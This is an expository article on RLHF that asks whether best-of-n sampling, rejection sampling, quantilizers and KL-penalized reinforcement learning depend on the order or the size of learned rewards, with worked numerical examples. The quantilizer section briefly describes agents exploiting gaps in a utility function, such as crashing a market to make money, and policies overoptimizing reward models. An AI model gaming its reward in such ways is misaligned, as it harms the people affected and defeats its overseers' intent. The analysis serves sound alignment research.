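# Order or magnitude: how policy optimization methods use learned rewards

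## What is a learned reward, and what does it mean to use only its order?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks such as summarizing, giving advice or chatting, where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against that reward model. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a large language model.

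The reward model gives each response a number. Some optimization methods depend only on which number is highest, while others depend on how far apart the numbers are. The choice of method matters because annotators' comparisons record only which of two responses they preferred, not how much better it was. The size of a reward difference comes from developers' assumption about how such differences relate to how often people choose one response over the other.

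### From comparisons to numbers

An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and picks one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the reward r(x,y).

To connect these numbers with the annotators' choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. Each competitor has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a match is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its reward, the chance that y beats y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

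P(y beats y′) = sigmoid(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, annotators pick each one half the time. They pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3.

Fitting the model means adjusting the network until the choices that annotators actually made become as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes the loss

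loss = −log sigmoid(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. A pair with equal rewards costs 0.69. A gap of 3 in the right direction brings the cost down to 0.05, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction raises it to 1.31. If many annotators judged the same pair and 73% of them chose y⁺, the average loss would be lowest at a difference of about 1.

Real data sets rarely allow that. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that annotators typically compare a given response with another only once. By contrast, a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots with the same statistical model had more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each chatbot on average. With a single verdict, the loss for a pair keeps falling as the reward gap widens, so the loss for that pair sets no limit on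 the gap. The gap stays limited because the same network has to score thousands of other pairs and because developers usually stop training after one pass through the data. The size of a reward difference is therefore largely an extrapolation from similar pairs.

It also rests on an assumption about people, which Sun and colleagues spell out. Every response has a fixed underlying value, each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the Gaussian cumulative distribution in place of the sigmoid. If 90% of annotators prefer response A to a reference answer and 99.9% prefer response B to it, the logistic model puts A and B 2.2 and 6.9 units above the reference, a ratio of 3.1. The Gaussian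 model puts them 1.3 and 3.1 units above, a ratio of 2.4. Both models give the same order, but because the ratios differ, no change of units can make the sizes match.

Even with the right link, a reward difference measures how much annotators agree that one response is better, not how much better it is. Two answers that differ by one spelling mistake can get very different rewards because nearly everyone picks the correctly spelled one, even though the mistake matters little. When Meta trained its Llama 2 models, it tried to recover some of the information about how much better a response is. It added a margin to the loss, so that pairs annotators had rated further apart needed a wider reward gap. According to Lambert, the team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk with scale.

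In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting mismatch between training reward models to capture relative preferences and optimizing language models on absolute magnitudes. They consider these magnitudes noisy and poorly calibrated, which is a reason to distrust them but doesn't show that a method does better without them. Sun and colleagues also prove that, under regularity conditions, a neural Bradley–Terry reward model predicts preference probabilities more accurately as the data grow. Where the Bradley–Terry link roughly holds, a large difference in reward therefore carries information about how reliably people would choose one response over the other.

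### Policies and the distance between them

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each with a probability that depends on the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. This makes the model a policy π(y|x), a probability distribution over the responses y to a prompt x. Optimization starts from the base policy π₀, usually the model after instruction training.

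The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the base policy. To compute it, one draws responses from the new policy, takes for each the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, and averages:

KL(π‖π₀) = average, over y drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. A policy that always returns one particular response has a divergence of log(1/q), where q is the base policy's probability of giving that response. This is 0.7 if the base policy gave the response half the time, and 4.6 if it gave it one time in a hundred. Moving towards responses that the base policy rarely writes therefore increases the divergence more than moving towards common ones.

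### Picking a response and training a policy

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model as it is. The base policy produces n responses to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

y* = the response with the highest r(x,yᵢ) among y₁, …, yₙ drawn from π₀.

The method does not train the policy, but it takes n times the computation for every answer. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products. A similar method, called rejection sampling in this literature, also fine-tunes the model on the selected responses. Successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

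Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The aim is a policy whose responses earn a high reward on average, after a charge for having moved away from the base policy:

maximize: (average of r(x,y) over y drawn from π) − β · KL(π‖π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty, and β is its strength. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began, which leaves it less room to increase reward. The problem has an exact solution, which reweights the base policy by an exponential of the reward. There are too many possible responses to calculate this solution directly, so developers approach it through many small policy-gradient steps.

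Such a step works on samples. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the optimizer shifts the model's parameters θ so that the response becomes more probable if it did better than a baseline and less probable if it did worse. The weight on this shift is the advantage, A:

change in θ ∝ A(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x).

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which the response becomes more likely. The sign of the advantage A determines whether the parameters move along that direction or against it, and the size of A determines how far. In the simplest case, A is the reward minus a baseline. One common baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 and the first has an advantage of 1 − 3.67 = −2.67.

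Widely used algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each update. Developers can subtract the KL penalty from the reward or add it to the loss as a separate term. Lambert reports that they have used the penalty less since turning from human preferences to reasoning tasks with checkable answers, where many omit it.

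*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) describes both best-of-n sampling and KL-penalized training with a single formula. The new probability of a response is proportional to its base probability times a weight f(r(x,y)), where f never decreases as the reward rises and may vary from prompt to prompt. The two methods differ in the shape of f, including whether that shape depends on the sizes of the rewards.

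### Stretching the rewards

We can test for this dependence by replacing the rewards of all responses to a prompt with other numbers in the same order, keeping any ties, and running the method again with everything else fixed, including n, β and the learning rate. If no such replacement changes the resulting policy, the method makes ordinal use of the reward, meaning that it depends only on which response has the higher one. If some replacement does change the policy, the method makes cardinal use of the reward, because it also depends on how much higher the reward is. The settings must stay fixed because retuning β after stretching the rewards can cancel part of the stretch's effect and make a cardinal method look ordinal.

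A small example is enough to run the test by hand. One prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with the following base probabilities and rewards:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Stretched reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 10 |

The order is the same in both versions.

The test applies to measurements as well as training methods. Developers judge reward models mostly by their accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model ranks the same way people do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy is purely ordinal, and they contrast it with reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two responses drawn independently from the policy. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves accuracy unchanged but increases the variance a hundredfold.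 Researchers therefore commonly normalize rewards before comparing models, but even then two models with identical rankings can separate the likely responses to very different degrees. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make policy-gradient training extremely slow if it barely separates the responses that the policy tends to write, so a benchmark that checks only the order misses a property that cardinal methods depend on.

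### A ladder of invariance

A method that fails the stretching test may still tolerate gentler changes. We can group these changes into three levels so that, for any single prompt, each level includes the one below it.

A per-prompt offset adds a constant C(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x, which leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on these differences, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine C(x) (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*).

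Next are affine transformations, which replace r with a·r + b, where a > 0. Differences between rewards may grow or shrink, but their ratios stay the same, so a difference twice as large as another remains twice as large. If one reward is an affine transformation of another, both rank all policies the same way by expected reward without a penalty, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves the converse.

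The proof starts from two rewards that rank all policies alike, so the average reward under the first is an increasing function of the average reward under the second. If a coin toss decides which of two policies answers, the mixture's average under either reward is a weighted average of the two policies' averages, with weights set by the coin's bias. The function must therefore preserve weighted averages for every pair of policies and every bias, and the only increasing functions that do so are straight lines. A KL penalty restricts the allowed changes to the reward further, because multiplying the reward by a factor a other than 1 changes the weight of the penalty relative to the reward.

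The top rung contains all monotone transformations, which preserve the order of rewards but can distort their proportions by any amount. A method is ordinal if it tolerates all of them. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be right only up to a monotone transformation, because its purpose is to identify good responses. That holds for picking the best of several candidates, but not for training on average reward, where a policy may have to choose between a small chance of a very high reward and a large chance of a moderate one. The order of the responses alone doesn't determine which choice has the higher average.

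Wang and colleagues start from the fact that every monotone transformation of a learned reward preserves the ranking of the responses. These transformations give the KL-penalized objective different best policies, unless they differ only by a constant. Anyone who trains on that objective therefore chooses a transformation, even if only by using the rewards from the Bradley–Terry fit unchanged.

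## Why does best-of-n sampling ignore the sizes of rewards, and when does it stop doing so?

Developers don't have to choose such a transformation for best-of-n sampling, because the method uses rewards only to find the highest-scoring of n responses. In the three-response example, A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and C has the highest reward and A the lowest. With n = 2, the user receives A only if both draws are A, which has a probability of 0.5² = 0.25. The probability that neither draw is C is 0.8² = 0.64. In those cases the winner is A or B, so B wins with a probability of 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. C wins with the remaining probability of 0.36. These probabilities depend only on the order of the rewards, so raising C's reward from 3 to 10 doesn't change them.

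### The distribution of the winner

The same reasoning works for any number of responses. Let u be a response's quantile, the share of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that have a lower reward. A language model can write a huge number of different long answers, so we start by treating the probability of each one as negligible and assuming that no two have the same reward. Under the base policy, u is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of the responses have a u below 0.1 and half have a u below 0.5.

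The winner of n draws has a quantile below t only if all n draws do, which has a probability of tⁿ. The density of the winner's quantile is the derivative of this, n·tⁿ⁻¹. Because the base policy's own density is 1 everywhere, this is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of a response:

π₍ₙ₎(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · n · u(x,y)^(n−1).

With n = 4, the best response becomes four times as likely as before and the median response half as likely. A response that outscores only a tenth of the others keeps 0.4% of its former probability. For any n, no response becomes more than n times as likely as before.

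A monotone transformation of the rewards preserves the ranking of responses, so every u stays the same and so does the policy. This holds even if each prompt has its own transformation. Best-of-n is therefore ordinal in the strict sense, for every n and every base policy.

### Win rate and divergence

Suppose we use the reward model to compare the winner of n draws with one fresh response from the base policy. All n + 1 responses come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score highest. The fresh response therefore wins with probability 1/(n+1), and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1).

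The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the winners, or log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. For a single draw, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the smallest of n such values, and the mean of the smallest is 1/n. The divergence is therefore

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
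| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

Neither quantity depends on the prompt or the reward model, so developers know both before sampling any responses. However, the win rate counts a response as a win when the reward model scores it higher, and people may prefer the other response.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence formula, which many papers have used as an exact value, is only an upper bound when responses are discrete, as a language model's are. A response with probability p takes up an interval of width p on the scale of u. The factor n·u^(n−1) rises across that interval, but the response can have only one factor, the average over the interval. This averaging removes some of the difference between the two policies, so the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives.

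In the three-response example with n = 2, the true divergence is 0.14, while the formula gives 0.19. The gap widens as n grows, because best-of-n eventually returns C almost every time and the true divergence approaches log(1/0.2) = 1.61, while the formula's value rises without limit. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 64%, below the 66.7% its formula gives, because the two policies sometimes give the same response.

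For long answers, the formula is usually close to the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is about 0.02 for n = 100 and a δ of one in a million. The error can be larger for prompts with one obvious answer. When they asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already well above the true divergence at n = 20. Because the formula overestimates divergence, researchers who used it to plot win rate against divergence made best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

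### Close to the best possible trade-off

Best-of-n wins almost as often as any policy can at the same KL divergence from the base policy. A response's quantile u is the chance that it beats a random response from the base policy, so a policy's win rate is the average u of its responses. The policy that maximizes this average under a KL penalty has the highest win rate for its divergence, and it reweights the base policy's responses in proportion to e^(cu) for some constant c. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* compares this optimum with best-of-n and finds that the win rates differ by less than one percentage point. The gap is largest at n = 2, where the paper's formulas give about 67.6% for the optimum and 66.7% for best-of-2, and it shrinks as n grows.

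The two policies differ more than their win rates do. At n = 2, best-of-n multiplies probabilities by 2u, which rises linearly from 0 for the worst response to 2 for the best. The exponential weights with the same divergence run from about 0.26 to 2.5, so the worst responses keep about a quarter of their probability. Beirami and colleagues also found, in an example with three responses, that best-of-n and the optimum reached nearly the same trade-off with visibly different policies.

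The result also assumes that win rate is the right goal, though it counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. Even if reward sizes are meaningful, so that C really is worth 10 rather than 3, best-of-2 returns it only 36% of the time. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* acknowledges that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale, but defends it for rewards that come only from binary preferences.

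### Procedures called rejection sampling

Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on the selected responses, so the model no longer needs n draws per answer. But developers use the name for several procedures that use rewards quite differently.

Keeping the highest-scoring response to each prompt, or the highest k, uses only the order of the rewards, so any transformation that preserves this order selects the same training data. Fine-tuning on enough of these responses should bring the policy close to the best-of-n distribution. In the BoNBoN experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this improved on the base policy only marginally. Adding a loss that contrasts the best of the n responses with the worst worked much better. That loss sets a target for how far training should raise the log-odds of the best response over the worst, equal to (n−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), or about 18 for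 n = 8. Because the target depends only on n, this loss also ignores the sizes of the rewards.

Lambert describes a variant that pools the responses to all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring pairs of prompt and response. His example has five prompts with four responses each. Choosing the best response to each prompt gives rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Choosing the five best pairs overall selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scores 0.6. If we add 1 to all four rewards for the fifth prompt, all four of its responses are among the five chosen. The selection therefore depends partly on per-prompt offsets, which the preference data do not determine.

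A fixed cut-off shared by all prompts has the same weakness. The developer keeps every response with a reward above some number, or draws responses until one exceeds it. In the three-response example, a cut-off of 5 rejects all three responses before the stretch and accepts C after it. The method would again depend only on the order of the rewards if the developer set a separate cut-off for each prompt, at the reward that only the top tenth of responses reach.

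Some developers normalize the rewards first. Reinforced self-training (ReST), for example, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and keeps responses above a threshold such as 0.7. If each prompt's rewards are rescaled separately, this removes offsets and units but preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. When the other two rewards are 0 and 3, raising B's reward from 1 to 2.5 moves its rescaled reward from 0.33 to 0.83, so B now passes the threshold even though the order of the responses hasn't changed.

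*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning on each prompt's best response with fine-tuning on every response above ReST's reward cut-off. Both methods used a 770-million-parameter model, and another language model compared the results with reference texts. On summaries of Reddit posts, the best-response method beat the reference 54% of the time and the cut-off method 34%. On a dialogue task, they won 25% and 16% of the time. The cut-off method may have done worse simply because it let through more mediocre responses, so these results don't show that ignoring the sizes of rewards caused the improvement.

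The authors' own method is closer to what statisticians mean by rejection sampling. A candidate response is accepted with probability

exp((r − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates that remain. In the example with β = 1, C is always accepted, B 13.5% of the time and A 5%. Weighting these rates by the base probabilities, C makes up 75% of the first acceptances. After the stretch it makes up 99.97%, so the procedure is plainly cardinal. Its target is the exponentially reweighted policy that solves the KL-penalized problem. Subtracting r_max cancels any per-prompt offset, which a fixed cut-off can't do.

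As β approaches 0, the procedure accepts only the highest-scoring candidate, and repeating it yields the top k. As β grows very large, it accepts every candidate. Liu and colleagues tested several values of β by choosing 8 of 64 candidate summaries, pairing them and training on the pairs. A β of 0.5 gave a higher win rate than 0, 0.05 or 5, so graded acceptance did better than keeping the top eight. But the win rates came from the same reward model used to select the responses. Human raters also preferred the method's summaries, though they compared them with summaries from models trained on unselected samples or on the original preference data, not from a model trained on the top eight.

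The paper objects that top-k selection trusts the reward model "too much without any regularization." This is too strong, since n already limits how far best-of-n can move from the base policy. But best-of-n ignores how close two rewards are. If two responses differ by 0.01 in reward, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators would split almost evenly, yet best-of-n always returns the higher-reward response. At β = 0.5, statistical rejection sampling would accept the lower-reward response 98% as often as the other. If the rewards differed by 5, it would almost never accept the lower-reward response.

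### Small changes that bring the sizes back

Best-of-n is ordinal only as long as a single reward decides each winner outright. Several common modifications break this condition.

A transformation that gives two different rewards the same value creates a tie, which can change the result of best-of-n. If we cap rewards at 1, B and C tie. With ties broken at random, best-of-2 then returns B with probability 0.45 and C with probability 0.30, compared with 0.39 and 0.36 before the cap. Rounding can also create ties by accident. The sigmoid function strictly preserves order mathematically, but in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the sigmoids of 7 and 10 both round to exactly 1. When rewards are only 0 or 1, most responses are tied. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer with probability 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a single response is correct, and does not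 rank the correct ones.

Softmax selection picks response i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/T), instead of always returning the response with the highest reward. The temperature T sets how strongly the choice favours high rewards. With two draws and T = 1, the method chooses between them with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, as if a random annotator had chosen. In the example, C appears with probability 0.336 before the stretch and 0.360 after it. The effect is small because C already wins most of its pairs. As T approaches 0, the method becomes best-of-n. As n grows with T fixed, the result approaches the KL-penalized optimum with β = T, so more draws make the method more sensitive to the sizes of the rewards.

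**Averaging reward models.** Developers sometimes average the rewards from several models to even out their errors. Suppose one model gives responses A, B and C the rewards 0, 1 and 3, and another gives them 0, 4 and 1. The averages are 0, 2.5 and 2, so best-of-n picks B. If the first model's reward for C were 10 instead of 3, C's average would rise to 5.5 and best-of-n would pick C, even though both models still rank the responses in the same order as before. Adding a constant to all of one model's rewards for a prompt wouldn't change the choice, because every response's average would shift equally. But a model whose rewards are more spread out has more influence on the average. Averaging ranks instead of rewards would use only each model's ordering, but whether B or C came out ahead could then depend on which other responses were sampled.

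**Adding rewards for different properties.** The arithmetic is the same when a developer adds a reward for helpfulness to one for harmlessness. But while two models of the same property can in principle be put on a common scale, with two different properties someone has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, and that can't be learned from either set of comparisons. Which response has the highest sum would depend on this decision even if both reward models predicted annotators' choices perfectly.

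### Quantilizers

Before best-of-n became common for language models, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a similar ordinal method for artificial agents, called the quantilizer. It was meant to be safer than an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which could exploit anything its utility function leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes her work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its goal includes no penalty for one.

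A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person would likely take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. In the three-response example with q = 0.5, the top half is B and C. The quantilizer returns B 60% of the time and C 40%, both before and after the stretch.

Taylor proved a bound on the harm this can do. Suppose each action does some amount of harm, never negative, that the utility function misses. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so the expected harm can rise by no more than the same factor. If the base distribution leads to a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten thousand. The bound holds however badly the utility function misjudges the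 harm, but it is useful only if disasters are rare under the base distribution. The forum post *when to use quantilization* argues that we can expect this because people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but ought not to forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

MIRI also reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, the way to maximize expected utility is to raise the best action's probability to that limit, then the next best's, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. How much better one action is than the next doesn't affect this procedure, so quantilization needs only their order. A KL penalty, by contrast, sets no hard limit. The penalty grows as an action's probability rises, so whether a further rise is worthwhile depends on the size of the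 reward.

Best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely, so it has the same bound on expected cost as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The quantilizer gets more reward under this bound. In the example with n = 2, its average reward is 1.8, compared with 1.47 for best-of-2. The quantilizer also moves further from the base policy, with a divergence of 0.69 compared with 0.14.

Beirami and colleagues give formulas for drawing until a response clears a cut-off, which is quantilization if the cut-off marks the top fraction q for that prompt. The win rate is 1 − q/2, the divergence is log(1/q), and the average number of draws is 1/q. With q = 0.1, this method takes ten draws on average and wins 95% of the time, compared with 90.9% for best-of-10. But if its divergence is limited to best-of-10's 1.40, it has to accept roughly the top quarter of responses, and its win rate falls to 87.7%.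 The better method therefore depends on whether the main constraint is computation, the worst-case number of draws or divergence. Unlike best-of-n, the cut-off method also needs a good estimate of where the top fraction begins for each prompt.

Quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution and, according to MIRI, do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. They also do poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of several decisions separately, the limits multiply, so with q = 0.1 a sequence of three actions can become a thousand times as likely as under the base distribution. For a single best-of-n choice, the limit grows in proportion to n, and with enough draws best-of-n can overoptimize too.

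## Where do the sizes of rewards enter reinforcement learning?

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty sets no hard limit on how likely a response can become. How far the policy moves depends on the sizes of the rewards, as the exact solution of the penalized problem shows.

### The exact solution

For a single prompt, the aim is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. At the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another can't improve this objective, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every response. Its worth on response y is

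r(x,y) − β · ( log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + 1 ).

The first part is the reward gained. The second is the increase in the penalty, which grows as y becomes more likely than it was under the base policy. Setting the whole expression equal to the same constant for all responses and solving for π gives

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the solution as the base policy, exponentially tilted by the reward.

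Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt:

π*(y|x) / π*(y′|x) = π₀(y|x) / π₀(y′|x) · exp( (r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) / β ).

In the three-response example, the base policy's odds of C against B are 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. With β = 1, the reward difference of 2 multiplies these odds by e² ≈ 7.4, which gives 4.9. After the stretch, the difference is 9, so the factor is about 8,100 and the odds are about 5,400. C's probability rises from 75% to 99.97%. These figures match those for statistical rejection sampling, which targets the same policy.

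At β = 1, the factor exp(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) equals the odds that an annotator prefers y to y′ under the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators choose one response 73% of the time, the optimal policy multiplies its odds against the other by 2.7. Developers often use a much smaller β. At β = 0.05, the same split multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Training usually stops long before the policy reaches this optimum, where a mild preference among annotators can make the policy nearly certain to favor one response over the other.

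### Reward scale and β

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number a changes the objective to

(average of a·r) − β · KL = a · ( (average of r) − (β/a) · KL ).

The factor a in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the rewards by a has the same effect as dividing β by a. For example, doubling all rewards at β = 1 gives the same policy as leaving them unchanged and setting β to 0.5. If we know that a reward model's scores run from 0 to 3, we still can't infer anything about the resulting policy unless we also know β. Two teams that both report β = 0.05 may be applying very different penalties relative to their rewards if their reward models use different scales.

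| Rewards of A, B, C | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 15.3% | 75.3% |
| 0, 1, 3 (or 0, 2, 6 with β = 1) | 0.5 | 0.6% | 2.7% | 96.7% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 99.97% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 3.83 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 75.4% |

Retuning β can undo a change of units, but not a change in the ratios between reward differences. In the last row, a β of 3.83 brings C back to about 75% with the stretched rewards, but A is now more likely than B, whereas B was more likely with the original rewards.

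### Without a penalty, the optimum depends only on order

If β is zero, the objective is just the average reward. Moving probability from a lower-scoring response to the highest-scoring one raises that average, so the best policy always returns the top response. In the example this is C, whether its reward is 3 or 10. Best-of-n also returns the top response in the limit as n goes to infinity. With no penalty and a policy that is free to do anything on each prompt, expected-reward maximization therefore has an ordinal optimum, even though the objective is an average of reward sizes. The optimum depends only on which response ranks first, so swapping A and B leaves it unchanged. If several responses tie for the top, as often happens when rewards are only 0 or 1, any mixture of them is optimal.

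*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the expected-reward objective itself, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized objective has a unique maximizer, which gives every response a nonzero probability if the base policy does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. This is formally right, but a nonzero probability can be very small. In the stretched example at β = 1, the best policy returns A about once in 9,000 tries, so few users would see any difference from a collapsed policy.

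Reward sizes therefore affect reinforcement learning through the KL penalty and anything else that keeps training from reaching this one-response optimum. Other obstacles include parameters shared between prompts, a limited number of training steps and, often, a requirement that the policy stay somewhat random.

### Prompts that share parameters

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. Suppose a small model can learn to write either long answers or short ones, but can't learn to choose between them by prompt. The long answer scores 1 point more than the short one on a request for an explanation, and 3 points less on a simple factual question. If the two prompts are equally common, short answers get the higher average reward. If the gap on the factual question were 0.5 points instead of 3, long answers would,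 even though the order of the answers to each prompt is the same.

Larger models can tell such prompts apart, but their training still adds up the gradients from many prompts. With plain expected-reward training, multiplying all the reward gaps for one prompt by ten also multiplies its contribution to the gradient by ten. Prompts with widely spread rewards therefore have more influence on the shared parameters.

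Limited parameters also change what the KL-penalized objective does. For any policy π, the objective equals

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

If the network can't represent the tilted policy π*, it can at best minimize KL(π‖π*). This divergence heavily penalizes writing responses that are rare under π*, but penalizes leaving out common ones much less. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with a bigram policy, which chooses each token from the previous token alone. With β at 0.02, 99.6% of the trained policy's outputs were valid, but they had little variety. On average across eight random base models, the policy's total variation distance from the target distribution was 0.70, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Another bigram policy could get as close as 0.36, so the limits of this kind of policy account for only about half of the distance. The tilting formula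 gives the objective's optimum, and a network that can't reach it may end up with far less variety than the formula predicts.

### Policies that have to stay random

When a policy must keep some randomness, training has to compare mixtures of responses. Suppose the only choices are to return B every time, or to return A and C half the time each. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the mixture earns 1.5 on average, more than B's 1. If C's reward were 1.5, the mixture would earn 0.75 and B would be better, although the order of the rewards is the same. Developers may require randomness, for instance by adding a bonus for a spread-out distribution, to encourage exploration or keep answers varied.

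*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different way to preserve variety, which is to divide the reward of each sampled outcome by the policy's current probability of producing it. A common outcome then no longer gains just from appearing more often, and the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With no KL penalty, it would return B 25% of the time and C 75% in the original example, and 9% and 91% after the stretch. This method avoids collapse, but makes the policy depend directly on ratios between rewards, which preference comparisons don't determine.

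### Training that stops early

The sizes of rewards affect training even when the unpenalized optimum depends only on their order. At the start of training, the average reward in the three-response example is 0.9, so B, with a reward of 1, has an advantage of 0.1. After the stretch, the average is 2.3 and B's advantage is −1.3. Sampling B therefore makes it more likely before the stretch and less likely after it, though B ranks second both times. With enough training, both policies would return only C. But developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts, so the result depends on how far the policy has got.

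The path also explains why the tilting formula can greatly overstate the influence of rare responses. Suppose the base policy gives a response with probability one in a billion, and the reward model scores it 30 points above all others. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives that response more than 99.9% of the time, because e³⁰ is about ten trillion. But a training run that samples a million responses has only about a 0.1% chance of including it even once.

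*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses this to classify errors in a reward model by their effect on training. It proves that errors on responses with a low learned reward, or a low probability under the initial policy, have a negligible effect on the outcome. Responses with a mediocre learned reward can do more harm, because they can attract probability and hold the policy in place for an arbitrarily long time. Giving a mediocre response a reward below its true value can therefore speed up training, because the policy is less likely to get stuck there before reaching a better response. Lowering the reward need not change the order of the responses, in which case it would not help best-of-n.

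### Why equally accurate reward models train at different speeds

The variance of the rewards measures how well a reward model separates the responses that a policy tends to write. In the exact solution, as 1/β rises from zero and the policy moves away from the base policy, the average reward rises at a rate equal to this variance under the current policy. In the three-response example, the starting rate is 1.29 with the original rewards and 15.0 with the stretched ones.

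Razin and colleagues prove a related result for policy-gradient training of any model that writes one token at a time. They consider how long the average reward takes to rise by a fixed amount, where the reward can be the learned one or the true one. This time is at least proportional to

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, the minimum time rises by a factor of ten. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient nearly vanishes when the variance is low. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives of the objective nearly vanish too, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly after a slow start. The theorem holds with or without a KL penalty, but it assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps.

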